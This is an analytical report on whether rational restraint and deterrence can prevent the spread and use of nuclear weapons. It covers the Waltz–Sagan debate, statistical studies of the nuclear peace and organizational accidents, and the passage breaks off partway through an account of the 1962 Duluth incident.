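# Is rational restraint an adequate safeguard against the spread of catastrophic technologies?

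## What it means to rely on rational restraint

Rational restraint means choosing not to acquire or use a dangerous technology because one expects to lose more than one would gain. Nuclear weapons are the standard case. Nine states have them, and nobody has used one in war since August 1945. Many strategists credit leaders' fear of retaliation. Critics reply that this fear is enough only if every leader who could order an attack judges the consequences roughly correctly in every crisis. The argument began among nuclear strategists and now extends to biological weapons and advanced artificial intelligence, which a company, a small group or one person may be able to use.

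Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology to more states, groups or individuals. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of nuclear deterrence, preferred the word "spread". His *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) separates horizontal spread, in which new countries get the bomb, from the vertical growth of arsenals in countries that already have it. In this report, proliferation means only horizontal spread.

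Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. Waltz distinguished it from defence, which dissuades an attacker by making the attack hard to carry out. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications facing Germany, was built for defence in this sense. A country with a purely deterrent force cannot block an attack and relies on the attacker's fear of retaliation.

Fear of retaliation can be enough to deter an attack. An attack is not worthwhile if the chance of retaliation, as the attacker estimates it, multiplied by the loss it would bring, exceeds the gain. If a leader values a disputed province at 1 and his own cities at 1,000, any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand should deter him.

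Fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear attacker only if the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after being hit. This ability is called second-strike capability, and it is usually provided by missile submarines hidden at sea. Where two rivals lack it, each can hope to disarm the other in one surprise attack, so each has a reason to strike first. According to Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, waiting is the better choice for a defender only if it has forces that survive, adequate warning, and a command system that still functions after an attack.

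### What "rational" means

"Rational" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Zagare (2013) explains in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now* that most game theorists call people rational when they take the actions they believe will further their goals, even if the goals are wrong-headed and the beliefs false. He calls this instrumental rationality and contrasts it with procedural rationality, in which a nearly all-knowing decision-maker coolly weighs every option. Waltz needed to assume little more than instrumental rationality. In his view, leaders only have to be "sensitive to costs", a phrase his chief critic, Scott Sagan, quotes from him in Sagan's half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate between the two men first published as a book in 1995.

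A leader can be rational in this sense without being wise or kind. Cimbala calls it a rationality of means but not of ends, and a leader who values something above his country's survival can be rational and still not be deterred. Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives the example of an isolated elite such as North Korea's, whose members might rather use nuclear weapons than lose power.

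A rational leader can also start a war by mistake. If a false alarm convinces a president that an attack is under way and he fires back, he has acted on his preferences and beliefs, but that belief was wrong. In the Harvard lecture *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) classes such a launch as a deliberate decision made in error. It falls under the wider term "inadvertent use", which means use that results from error, false information or loss of control rather than from a considered decision to start a war.

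Psychologists have raised a different doubt. Chatham House points to evidence that people's preferences shift with how a choice is framed, that biases affect what they notice, and that they handle probabilities badly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. People often refuse low offers, even though they lose money by doing so. Refusing may still be rational on Zagare's definition, since the player may want to punish unfairness more than he wants the money. The experiment casts more doubt on whether a rival's choices can be predicted than on the assumption of rationality, and a government that makes a threat has to predict what the other side will count as a loss.

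### Restraint in acquiring and restraint in using

A government can decline to build a weapon, or build one and decline to use it. The reasons for these two choices differ and may even conflict.

Waltz gave seven motives for wanting the bomb:

- matching a rival great power
- doubt that an ally would retaliate on one's behalf
- a nuclear-armed adversary and no nuclear ally
- fear of an adversary's conventional forces
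- escape from a ruinous conventional arms race
- offensive war
- prestige

He thought offensive war an unlikely motive and expected new nuclear states to come mainly from the four motives that concern allies, adversaries and the price of conventional arms. A government acting on those motives is weighing benefits against risks and burdens, so the prudence that keeps it from firing a weapon may well be what led it to build one. Bunn's guess about Iran follows this pattern. He thinks the recent wars have made an Iranian bomb within ten years more likely because they strengthened Iran's reasons to want a deterrent.

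Not every case of holding back is rational restraint, either. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, says it is the only country to have done so, and he attributes its disarmament policy since then to humanitarian principle (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). Such a conviction may survive a change in costs and gains that would end restraint based on calculation.

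Restraint in using nuclear weapons can depend on a threat to use them. According to Frederick Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, the view dates from the 1950s that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal, and so irrational, while a serious threat to start one in reply to an attack could be entirely rational. An adversary has to believe the threat, so states make visible preparations to carry it out. They may also try to convince the adversary that, past a certain point, they could lose control of events. A state that deters in this way holds back from using its weapons while staying ready to use them, and accepts some danger in doing so. Opponents of nuclear weapons treat this danger as the central flaw in deterrence. Kuramitsu (2025), in *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers*, reports that the states that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of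 Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, see deterrence as "posited on the very existence of nuclear risk".

### Safeguards for when judgement fails

Other safeguards depend less on the restraint of the people they guard against. Denial keeps a technology from an actor by controlling materials, equipment, knowledge or access. It matters most against actors who are hard to deter with threats, such as a terrorist group without cities or territory, which offers few targets for retaliation. Bunn cites government studies which found that a terrorist group could plausibly make a crude bomb if it got the material, and he counts about 20 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Guarding uranium well stops such a group from getting it, whether or not its members care about the consequences of using a bomb.

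Verification is inspection or monitoring that shows whether a party is keeping a commitment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, relies on it. Inspectors can miss things. Bunn concludes from Iran's nuclear archive that some facilities and activities in Iran went undetected.

Physical safeguards act on the weapon itself. A coded lock, for example, prevents anyone without the code from detonating a warhead. Sagan adds secure storage, safer warhead design and personnel screening. He also recommends keeping weapon components apart from the missiles or aircraft that would deliver them, and putting civilians in charge of the warheads. Defences, such as interceptor missiles, are for use after deterrence has failed.

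These measures can weaken restraint as well as support it, because they may change how those who hold the technology behave. Sagan warned that help with weapon safety might persuade a new nuclear state that it could safely keep a large arsenal on high alert. Waltz thought national missile defences were more dangerous than the slow spread of nuclear weapons, because even the prospect of such defences pushes rivals to enlarge their arsenals (quoted in Krepon 2009, on the blog *Arms Control Wonk*).

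### The argument in premises

The case against relying on rational restraint comes down to four premises:

1. The arrangement fails if one holder, once, acts against its own interest, on false information or without authority.
2. Such failures recur.
3. The harm may be irreversible.
4. The resulting risk is higher than anyone should accept when further safeguards are available.

The closest official version of this argument comes from the states in the nuclear ban treaty (TPNW), for whom the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt coordinated a report on their security concerns. VCDNP's *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) summarizes the case as being that deterrence rests on assumptions of "stability, predictability, and rationality" and is bound to fail eventually. The opening summary of the report itself, the TPNW Meeting of States Parties' *Rapport du coordonnateur du processus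 consultatif* (2025), is more guarded, stating that nobody can be certain whether deterrence works but that nobody can rule out its failure. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it is not enough to support the premise that failures recur. That premise needs evidence about how often leaders, officers and warning systems go wrong.

Waltz disputed the idea that one failure of restraint would make restraint collapse everywhere. He granted that a faction in a civil war might fire a nuclear warhead, but called that a national tragedy, not an international one, because it was the imaginable use least likely to spread. In a war between nuclear states, he expected fear of larger warheads to make both sides draw back. If he was right, restraint could survive a single use, and the harm would be limited. His expectation about war between nuclear states remains a prediction, because no such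 war has involved the use of a nuclear weapon.

Most of the disagreement is about whether failures recur. A near-miss is an incident that might have led to nuclear use or another catastrophe but did not, and people often dispute how close it came. Defenders of rational restraint point to the decades without nuclear war and say that the famous incidents were less close than critics claim. Sagan holds that military organizations, with their own routines and interests, can thwart leaders who fully intend to be rational. Krepon objects that Waltz assumes ever-present rationality and "the absence of Murphy's Law".

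Hardly anyone denies that a large nuclear exchange would do irreversible harm, but this is less clear for other technologies. After an airliner crashes, for example, investigators can find the fault and the industry can correct it. This is one reason to be careful when comparing other technologies with nuclear weapons.

One can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion about acceptable risk. Waltz believed that nuclear weapons make war between their owners less likely, so a safeguard that removed them would make such wars more likely again. Others object that the safeguards themselves do harm. John Mueller's chapter in a collection by Sokolski, Sapolsky and colleagues is subtitled "The Destructive Consequences of Anti-Proliferation Policy". Bunn takes a middle position. He agrees that deterrence makes a rational decision to begin a nuclear war hard to imagine, but he would keep it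 as only part of the answer and add measures at each step from peace to crisis, from crisis to conflict and from conflict to nuclear use. The ban-treaty states go furthest. At their review conference in December 2026, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, they called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons "imperative", according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

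### What "adequate" means

As that conference opened, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that nuclear dangers had reached an "unacceptable level", according to Africanews. She may be right, but she didn't say what level would be acceptable. Without that threshold, people who agree on every fact about nuclear risk can still disagree about whether restraint is adequate.

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explain why no single number can settle which risks are acceptable. People accept or reject a risk as part of a choice between options, and their decision depends on the options they consider and on their values and beliefs. A usable standard therefore has to state a yearly probability, a period, a scale of harm, and the alternatives being compared. Regulators of reactors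 and airliners have expressed some of their standards as numbers.

The risk of failure depends heavily on the period considered. Bunn remarks that even a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up. If the yearly chance p stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the probability of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For one in a thousand, that gives about 5 per cent over 50 years, 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a millennium. Any arrangement with a constant risk above zero will "fail eventually" in this sense, including many that people live with contentedly. People should worry when a failure they could not recover from has a large probability within a period they care about.

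Comparison is harder still because the alternatives to deterrence also carry risks, including conventional war between great powers. Kmentt (2025), in *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons*, proposes a rule instead of a numerical estimate. Because there is more evidence about the consequences and risks of nuclear weapons than about the stability of deterrence, governments should act prudently and pursue elimination. A government that trusts its deterrent can use the same rule to ask for evidence that disarmament would be stable. Kmentt's side has a stronger argument about who bears the danger, since states that renounced nuclear weapons would suffer from a war between states that kept them, and had no say in the decision. Fischhoff and colleagues would add that there is no value-free way to weigh one population's security against another's exposure.

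Few real regimes rely on restraint alone. Nuclear-armed states combine threats with guards, codes, inspections and, at times, negotiated limits, so the practical question is often how much they depend on restraint. That can change over time. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, so more now depends on the two governments' own judgement. Dependence on restraint also varies with the threat. Guards and locked stores are the main protection against theft by terrorists, and coded locks offer some protection against an officer who acts without orders. The locks do little to stop a leader who has the authority to launch and decides to do so, because the codes exist so that his order can be carried out.

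## The case that restraint is enough

Leaders who can order a nuclear launch know that it would bring retaliation against their own countries. Waltz based his 1981 argument on that knowledge and concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared". In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace", and he maintained that view through successive editions of his debate with Scott Sagan.

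### Costs that are hard to miss

Waltz started from the reasons leaders go to war with conventional weapons. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War on scant information because they expected an easy victory. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 on a plan that needed several unlikely things to go right. Sane leaders could take such risks because any defeat looked distant and bearable, and the course of a war was so hard to predict that an optimist could always find grounds for hope.

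Nuclear weapons take those grounds away. A leader facing them only has to see that each warhead the enemy can deliver may destroy one of his cities. He does not have to compare armies or guess whether allies will stay loyal. It hardly matters if he misjudges whether he would lose two cities or ten, since either loss is far more than a border province is worth. Waltz thought that uncertainty about who will win a conventional war tempts leaders to fight, while uncertainty about whether their country will survive a nuclear war stops them.

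He added that nuclear weapons remove some of the motives for war. A country that relies on retaliation does not need extra territory as a buffer, so it has less reason to conquer its neighbours. It can also expect to gain less from war, because large gains invite retaliation and small gains are not worth the risk.

### How small a force is enough

Waltz set three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and hit back. Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. And nobody must be able to set it off by accident or without authority.

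He thought a small arsenal could meet all three. Warheads are light and easy to hide, so a new nuclear state might deploy ten real ones and ten dummies and let its rivals infer a larger number. To disarm it, an attacker would have to know how many warheads there were, where each one was, and that none would be moved or fired before the strike arrived. In 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90 per cent of them, but would not guarantee 100 per cent.

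The retaliation did not have to be enormous either. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as the loss of a fifth to a fourth of its people and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz called American estimates of this kind absurdly high. He disputed the doubts in a 1979 study about whether China could deter Moscow with 120 to 160 unreliable missiles and 80 obsolete bombers. He argued that Soviet leaders would reason that a few missiles might get through even if they had located virtually all of them, and that no objective was worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and perhaps Moscow.

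Since carrying out the threat to retaliate would be irrational, an attacker might strike in the hope that a rational victim would hold back. Waltz answered that no attacker can safely assume this. A country can sensibly start a conventional war if success is probable, but attack a nuclear state only if success is certain. Deterrence therefore needs only a victim who *may* retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling had called this kind of threat one "that leaves something to chance".

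Weak states might even find it easier than strong ones to make such threats believable. They could lose so much so quickly in a conventional war that a desperate nuclear reply is easy to imagine. But the same desperation might lead a government to carry out the threat. Waltz accepted this, and called nuclear use by a small state whose survival was at stake "responsible use". He relied on other countries to see the danger and not push a nuclear state that far.

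### Why leaders need not be perfectly rational

The phrase "sensitive to costs" came from the strategist Shai Feldman, whose work on Arab leaders Waltz used. Idi Amin, who slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, stopped goading Britain when it seemed that British troops might come to Uganda. Muammar Qaddafi of Libya accepted mediation in 1977 after Egypt bombed one of his air bases. Neither decision required elaborate reasoning. Waltz argued that nuclear peace depends on rulers' "aversion to running catastrophic risks", whether or not anyone would call them rational.

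Deterrence requires little rationality because the possible losses are so much larger than the gains. Suppose a leader values a disputed province at 1 and his own cities at 1,000, and the chance of retaliation is one in two. He could underestimate that chance by a factor of 400 and still have reason to hold back. Psychologists' finding that people handle probabilities badly therefore only slightly weakens the theory.

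But the room for error disappears if he believes that his cities are about to be hit anyway. He then expects to lose 1,000 even if he holds back, and small mistakes of judgement or information can decide what he does. Waltz recognised this danger when he dismissed as silly the idea that the Soviet Union would attack the United States because of unrest at home, but not the idea that it might attack because it believed an American attack was coming. He relied on others taking care not to make a nuclear state so nervous. Such care guards against deliberate provocation, but less well against a faulty radar, which no rival government controls.

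Hitler is the obvious hard case. Waltz judged that Hitler's calculations from 1936 to 1939 were realistic and that a threat of massive death in Germany would almost surely have deterred him then. But in 1945, facing defeat, Hitler might well have fired nuclear weapons whatever the consequences for Germany. Waltz replied that a ruler's authority fades when defeat is certain. He wrote that Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare in early 1945 and nobody responded. He also argued that no one would demand unconditional surrender from a nuclear state. His first point relies on subordinates disobeying their leader, which fits poorly with a theory about leaders' caution.

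If a weapon did go off, Waltz expected a few warheads to sober everyone and quickly de-escalate the fighting. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, described his nuclear world as one of "safety nets beneath safety nets". Sagan's main objection is to the assumption behind all of these safety nets, that military organizations will do what cautious leaders want.

### Selective proliferation and Iran

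If nuclear-armed rivals deter each other, the danger lies in rivalries where only one side has the bomb. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker modeled this idea in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation* (1982). They assumed that a conflict between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state may become nuclear, while fear of retaliation makes this unlikely between two nuclear states. In their model, as more states get the bomb, the chance that a conflict turns nuclear rises at first, then falls to zero when every state has it.

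A simplified version shows where the turning point lies. Suppose there are N states, k of them have nuclear weapons, and every pair is equally likely to fight. The number of mixed pairs, in which only one side has the bomb, is k(N − k), which is largest when half the states are armed. With 193 states and nine holders, about 9 per cent of all pairs are mixed. With 18 holders the figure is 17 per cent. On these assumptions, spread from today's level keeps making things worse until about 97 states have the bomb.

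The case for *selective* spread is better, because states are not equally likely to fight. Where one rivalry accounts for most of the danger, arming the second rival removes the most dangerous mixed pair (one armed state and one unarmed). But the new holder also forms a mixed pair with each of its unarmed neighbours. In a region of six states, going from one holder to two raises the number of mixed pairs from five to eight. The fall in risk to zero also depends on the assumption that nuclear pairs do not use their weapons on each other, which critics of deterrence reject. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker said that the evidence supported the assumption, but in 1982 there were few nuclear pairs to study.

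Waltz made the same kind of argument about Iran. In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, a 2012 Foreign Affairs essay, he blamed instability in the Middle East on Israel's nuclear monopoly and argued that an Iranian bomb would restore a balance. He thought that Iran's rulers wanted to survive, whatever they said in speeches, and would become more careful once they had the weapon, as he believed India and Pakistan had. He doubted that Iran would give a bomb to terrorists, because it would fear being found out, and he saw no reason for an Iranian bomb to set off a regional arms race when Israel's had not.

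He had said similar things about other feared governments. His example of a state that would have to grow cautious was Libya in the 1981 essay and Iraq in the later edition of his debate with Sagan, as The National Interest noted. China is the favourite precedent. An article on Good Authority says that the Soviet Union and the United States both considered preventive strikes to keep the bomb from Mao, whom they thought fanatical, and that China's foreign policy arguably became more accepting of the status quo once it had the bomb.

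Even if Waltz was right about how a nuclear Iran would behave, Iran would first have had to build the weapon. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities, when it had enriched uranium but no bomb. Waltz had written of Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor that such attacks achieve little and make the victim more determined and secretive. That may be true of Iran too, but it does not make the years spent building a bomb any safer. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises. Welcoming the slow spread of nuclear weapons means accepting this danger each time another state builds them.

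### What the statistics show

Political scientists have tested parts of the theory by counting conflicts. They usually take every pair of states in every year and record whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, and whether the two fought. They then estimate how the odds of fighting differ among these three groups, after allowing for other influences such as distance.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war fell steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but that war and lesser military disputes became more likely when only one did. It also found support for the stability-instability paradox, in which rivals who feel safe from nuclear war take more risks in smaller disputes.

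Earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight, which is a suspiciously large effect. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed the evidence with methods they considered more appropriate and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war. In a blog post, Bell and Miller (2013) attributed the figure to a computational error in the study they were replicating. In general, ratios of that size can appear when one group in the data has no wars at all. The statistical fit then keeps improving as the estimated odds approach zero, so the size of the resulting ratio means very little.

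A finding of "not significantly less likely" does not mean that the weapons have no effect. Suppose that an ordinary pair of states has a one in a thousand chance of going to war in any year. Pairs of nuclear states had accumulated very roughly 700 pair-years by 2000. If nuclear weapons made no difference, the chance of seeing no wars in that many pair-years would be 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50 per cent, so a record without wars could neither prove the theory nor count much against it. Bell and Miller also point out that many nuclear states are far apart and that great powers have other reasons to avoid fighting each other. They leave open the possibility that nuclear weapons deter particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

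The evidence is a little better on how other states treat a nuclear state. Beardsley and Asal examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violent aggression, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Bell and Miller found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict but not more war, apparently because states with a new bomb widen their interests and quarrel with new opponents. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyzes the same data and attributes that result to Bell and Miller's decisions to include every possible pair of states and to pool very different pairs in one model. With other methods, the emboldening effect is weaker, and nuclear-armed states are less likely to be the targets of disputes.

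Researchers also disagree about whether a stable nuclear balance leads to more small conflicts. Bell and Miller found no such pattern. Goldsmith and co-authors (2021) studied India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States before and after nuclear weapons arrived. They compared each pair with a "synthetic" one, a weighted blend of other cases used to estimate what would have happened without the bomb, and found only limited support for this idea. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) instead compares nuclear pairs by the strength of the incentive to strike first. In the paper's formal model, such an incentive makes conventional war much less likely, so a stable nuclear balance makes it more likely.

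Some of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflict to the data and found significantly more of it between pairs of nuclear states. This is consistent with Waltz's argument that nuclear powers could act more boldly "at the periphery" than at the centre. He gave America's long war in South-East Asia as an example, though people in the periphery might not consider the result peace.

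The secure retaliatory forces that Waltz wanted make a nuclear first strike pointless. But if Trager is right, they also make a limited conventional fight feel safer to start, for the same reason, and each such fight is another chance for error.

### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

A nuclear arsenal evidently does not stop others from attacking its owner. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and used them to strike air bases housing long-range bombers, some of them part of Russia's nuclear force. Iran fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024 and again, in much larger numbers, during the war of June 2025. In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, struck each other's territory for four days.

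Defenders of deterrence reply that it is meant only to prevent nuclear attack and all-out war. Waltz acknowledged this limit as early as 1981, writing that "where territorial claims are shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run". He thought that Israel's nuclear weapons could not protect the land it had occupied, and he knew that Egypt had attacked in October 1973 without expecting to win.

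Kashmir fits this description well. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into the Indian-held part of Kashmir, starting the Kargil conflict. According to War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, Indian forces had driven them back by early July, and with some American diplomacy the fighting ended that month with the old line restored. Pakistan gained nothing from starting the conflict.

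Ukraine's and Iran's attacks are harder for the theory to explain. Tel Aviv and air bases deep inside Russia are not disputed territory in the way Hebron is. Waltz had warned that anyone who attacks what is "unambiguously mine" risks great distress if the victim has second-strike forces. His defenders have to turn to another part of the argument, the balance of resolve. Ukraine was fighting an invasion, and in June 2025 Iran was answering Israeli air strikes. Both had more at stake than an ordinary aggressor, and neither could conquer its opponent.

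*Threading the Needle* (2025) makes this reply more precise. A state that uses conventional force against a nuclear opponent has to win while staying below the level at which the opponent might use nuclear weapons, and this restraint makes winning harder. Successful attacks of this kind should therefore be rare, and rarer still when the target arranges its forces so that escalation comes early. On this account, nuclear states can still be attacked, but their weapons keep the attacks limited.

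It also leaves a good deal to judgement. The attacker has to guess where the limit is, and the victim has to recognize that the attack is limited. Ukraine's drones hit aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia's published doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces among the possible grounds for nuclear use. Russia showed restraint by not responding with nuclear weapons, but its arsenal had not kept Ukraine from attacking.

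### What would count against the theory

In *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Krepon called Waltz's debate with Sagan "a completely unfair fight" because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This slightly overstates what Waltz has to get right, since he conceded that a lesser state might one day fire some of its weapons. A single explosion therefore would not refute his theory, but the concession makes it harder to say what would.

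The clearest counterexample would be a leader who had accurate information and still ordered a nuclear attack, in pursuit of some gain, on a country that could plainly retaliate. A war to conquer the undisputed territory of a nuclear state would also count heavily against the theory, as would a first nuclear use that led quickly to many more. None of these has happened. An accidental launch, or one ordered because of a false alarm, would show that leaders' caution was not enough, though they might still be as cautious as Waltz thought.

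Less dramatic predictions can already be tested. According to *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!* (d'Ambruoso, 2021), if nuclear war is unwinnable, crises should be rare, nuclear arms races should only waste resources, and fear of each other's defences should no longer dominate relations between rivals. Waltz expected new nuclear states to settle for modest arsenals and spend less on conventional arms.

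The theory's predictions have a poor record. Beardsley and Asal found that nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional assault, as if neither expected the other to show the restraint the theory predicts. China, which Waltz counted among the states not inclined to join an arms race, has rapidly enlarged its arsenal in the 2020s.

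Waltz blamed overspending on human error and on strategies meant for fighting wars instead of deterring them. But his whole case depends on the lesson of nuclear weapons being too plain to misread, and on his own account the two most experienced nuclear powers had misread it for decades when setting their budgets. His best answer is that a government that buys too many missiles loses only money. A leader deciding whether to fire them has far more reason to think carefully, provided he has the time and the facts.

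## The case that organizations defeat rational leaders

A president may dread nuclear war, but soldiers and engineers in large organizations guard the warheads, maintain the radars and write the launch procedures. In his debate with Waltz, Scott Sagan accepts that leaders mean to act rationally, but he argues that these organizations influence what leaders believe, which options they see and what happens to their orders.

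He builds on two ideas from organization theory. First, large organizations have only "bounded" rationality. Their members cannot reason out every problem afresh, so they follow standard procedures, settle for the first acceptable option and look for information where they have looked before. Second, the parts of an organization have different goals. A missile crew, a bomber command and a defence ministry each have budgets and careers to protect, and what suits one may be bad for the country.

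Waltz expected new nuclear states to look after their weapons because they had "every incentive to do so". Sagan thinks Waltz mistakes advice about what a rational state should do for a forecast of what real states will do. He checks the forecast against three requirements of stable deterrence: no preventive war while a rival is still building its arsenal, forces that can survive an attack, and no accidental or unauthorized use. Most of his evidence is American, because the records are fuller and because he considers the United States, with its professional military under firm civilian control, a hard test for his theory.

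### Preventive war

Waltz thought it irrational to attack a state that might already have even a few warheads. Sagan replies that military officers are more inclined than civilians to find such an attack attractive. Many of them expect war sooner or later, so fighting while their side is ahead looks better to them than waiting. They prefer offensive plans because the attacker chooses when to fight, and they regard managing the postwar world as the politicians' job.

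Senior American officers argued for preventive war, even after presidents had ruled it out. In September 1950, Truman fired Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, for advocating it to the press. General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff in August 1953 that the country might "continue blindly down a suicidal path" if it let the Soviet arsenal grow. Eisenhower was unpersuaded. In June 1954, he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government.

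Sagan does not claim that the United States nearly attacked, and some of his evidence counts against his argument. When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in November 1950, Truman's military and civilian advisers both recommended against using the bomb there. Preventive war also had civilian advocates, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs wanted the government to consider using nuclear weapons to strike China's nuclear sites. Civilian officials had no moral objection to an attack and held back partly because they feared Soviet retaliation, as Waltz would expect.

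Sagan predicted that preventive attacks would become more likely as the bomb reached states with weak civilian control. He was worried about Pakistan, whose military government attacked India in 1965 to get ahead of an Indian build-up. *Sagan Responds* argues that the Kargil conflict of 1999 happened because Pakistan had the bomb, which its generals thought would let them seize ground safely. Kargil was a military misjudgement, but it was not a preventive nuclear war. Civilian governments ordered the best-known attacks on nuclear programmes, those on Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025, so military bias is not needed to explain why the years before a state gets the bomb are dangerous.

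### Forces that can survive

According to Waltz, "no state wants delicate forces". Sagan answers that armed services buy what they value most, and concrete shelters take money that could buy missiles or aircraft.

In the mid-1950s the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, planned to send them in a crisis to overseas bases near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. It also required the facilities at each base to be built close together to save on pipelines and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed out the danger, but the plans changed only after the analysts went around the command and briefed senior air force leaders. The navy's leaders did not want the submarine-launched missiles that became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal, because submariners thought submarines were for sinking ships.

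The Soviet navy undermined its own missile submarines by posting a sign on a beach that told fishermen not to anchor because of a cable. An American submarine crew found the cable, tapped it and obtained the fleet's patrol plans. In the 1970s, American submarines trailed the Soviet ones in the Pacific. China tested a bomb in 1964 but lacked a secure second-strike capability until the early 1980s. Technical problems and the Cultural Revolution caused some of the delay, but Sagan notes that the officers in charge of the missiles kept asking for more and did little to protect those they had.

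This evidence favours Sagan's view of how armed services behave. But nobody attacked China during those vulnerable years. In 1969 the Soviet military rehearsed bombing China's nuclear sites, and the political leaders did not approve the plan. Sagan attributes their decision at least partly to an American nuclear alert. Waltz would say they held back because nobody could promise them that every Chinese warhead would be destroyed.

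Sagan's example of a vulnerable force that was attacked is Egypt's conventional air force in June 1967. President Nasser was calling his bombers a deterrent while most of the air force's planes were parked wing-tip to wing-tip. Its dawn patrols always landed at 7:30, and the Israelis struck at 7:45. Israel could miss a few bombers and still succeed because they carried ordinary bombs, but a government attacking a nuclear force would have to destroy every weapon. Waltz can therefore accept much of what Sagan says about vulnerability and still expect deterrence to hold.

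### Normal accidents

Sagan's account of accidents starts from *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow examined nuclear plants, chemical works and tankers. Perrow looked for two features in a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little room to stop. He argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. Such accidents are "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, even though they may be rare.

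Nuclear arsenals need many connected weapons, sensors and commands, and their designers make them respond quickly so that they can retaliate under attack. Blair (2014) recounts how a worker doing maintenance on an American missile dropped a tool, which punctured the fuel tank. The resulting explosion threw a 9-megaton warhead a thousand feet into the air.

Adding a backup protects less against failure when a single event can disable both it and the original, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Suppose two warning devices each fail once in a thousand uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. But if a single event, such as a fire in a shared cable duct, also disables both once in ten thousand uses, the pair fails about a hundred times as often. A backup can also introduce a fault of its own, because it is one more part that can interact with the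 rest of the system.

Sagan's best example comes from Thule in Greenland, where the United States had built a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would need to know whether its communications had failed or the Soviet Union had destroyed it. The air defence command therefore installed sensors to detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted its own source of information and kept a B-52 bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling overhead. Nobody at its headquarters or in the Pentagon imagined that the bomber might crash and one of its weapons explode. Such an explosion would have silenced the station and set off the sensors, just as a Soviet attack would. One of these bombers did crash near the base in January 1968, without a nuclear explosion.

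Sagan adds that organizations learn badly from such dangers. Senior people have reason to blame an operator, since firing him is easier than redesigning a procedure, so operators have reason to keep quiet. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. Someone then altered the evidence, and the investigators never told higher authorities what the officers had done.

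### The bear at Duluth

On 22 October 1962, at the start of the public crisis over Cuba, American commanders scattered about a third of the available interceptors in the upper Midwest to backup airfields, so that an attack on their home bases would not destroy them all. The next day some moved to Volk Field, an Air National Guard base in Wisconsin, carrying nuclear rockets for use against Soviet bombers. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, the command's own history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, describes backup airfields that could do little more than refuel and restart aircraft. Most had only a single, non-tactical line to their control centre.

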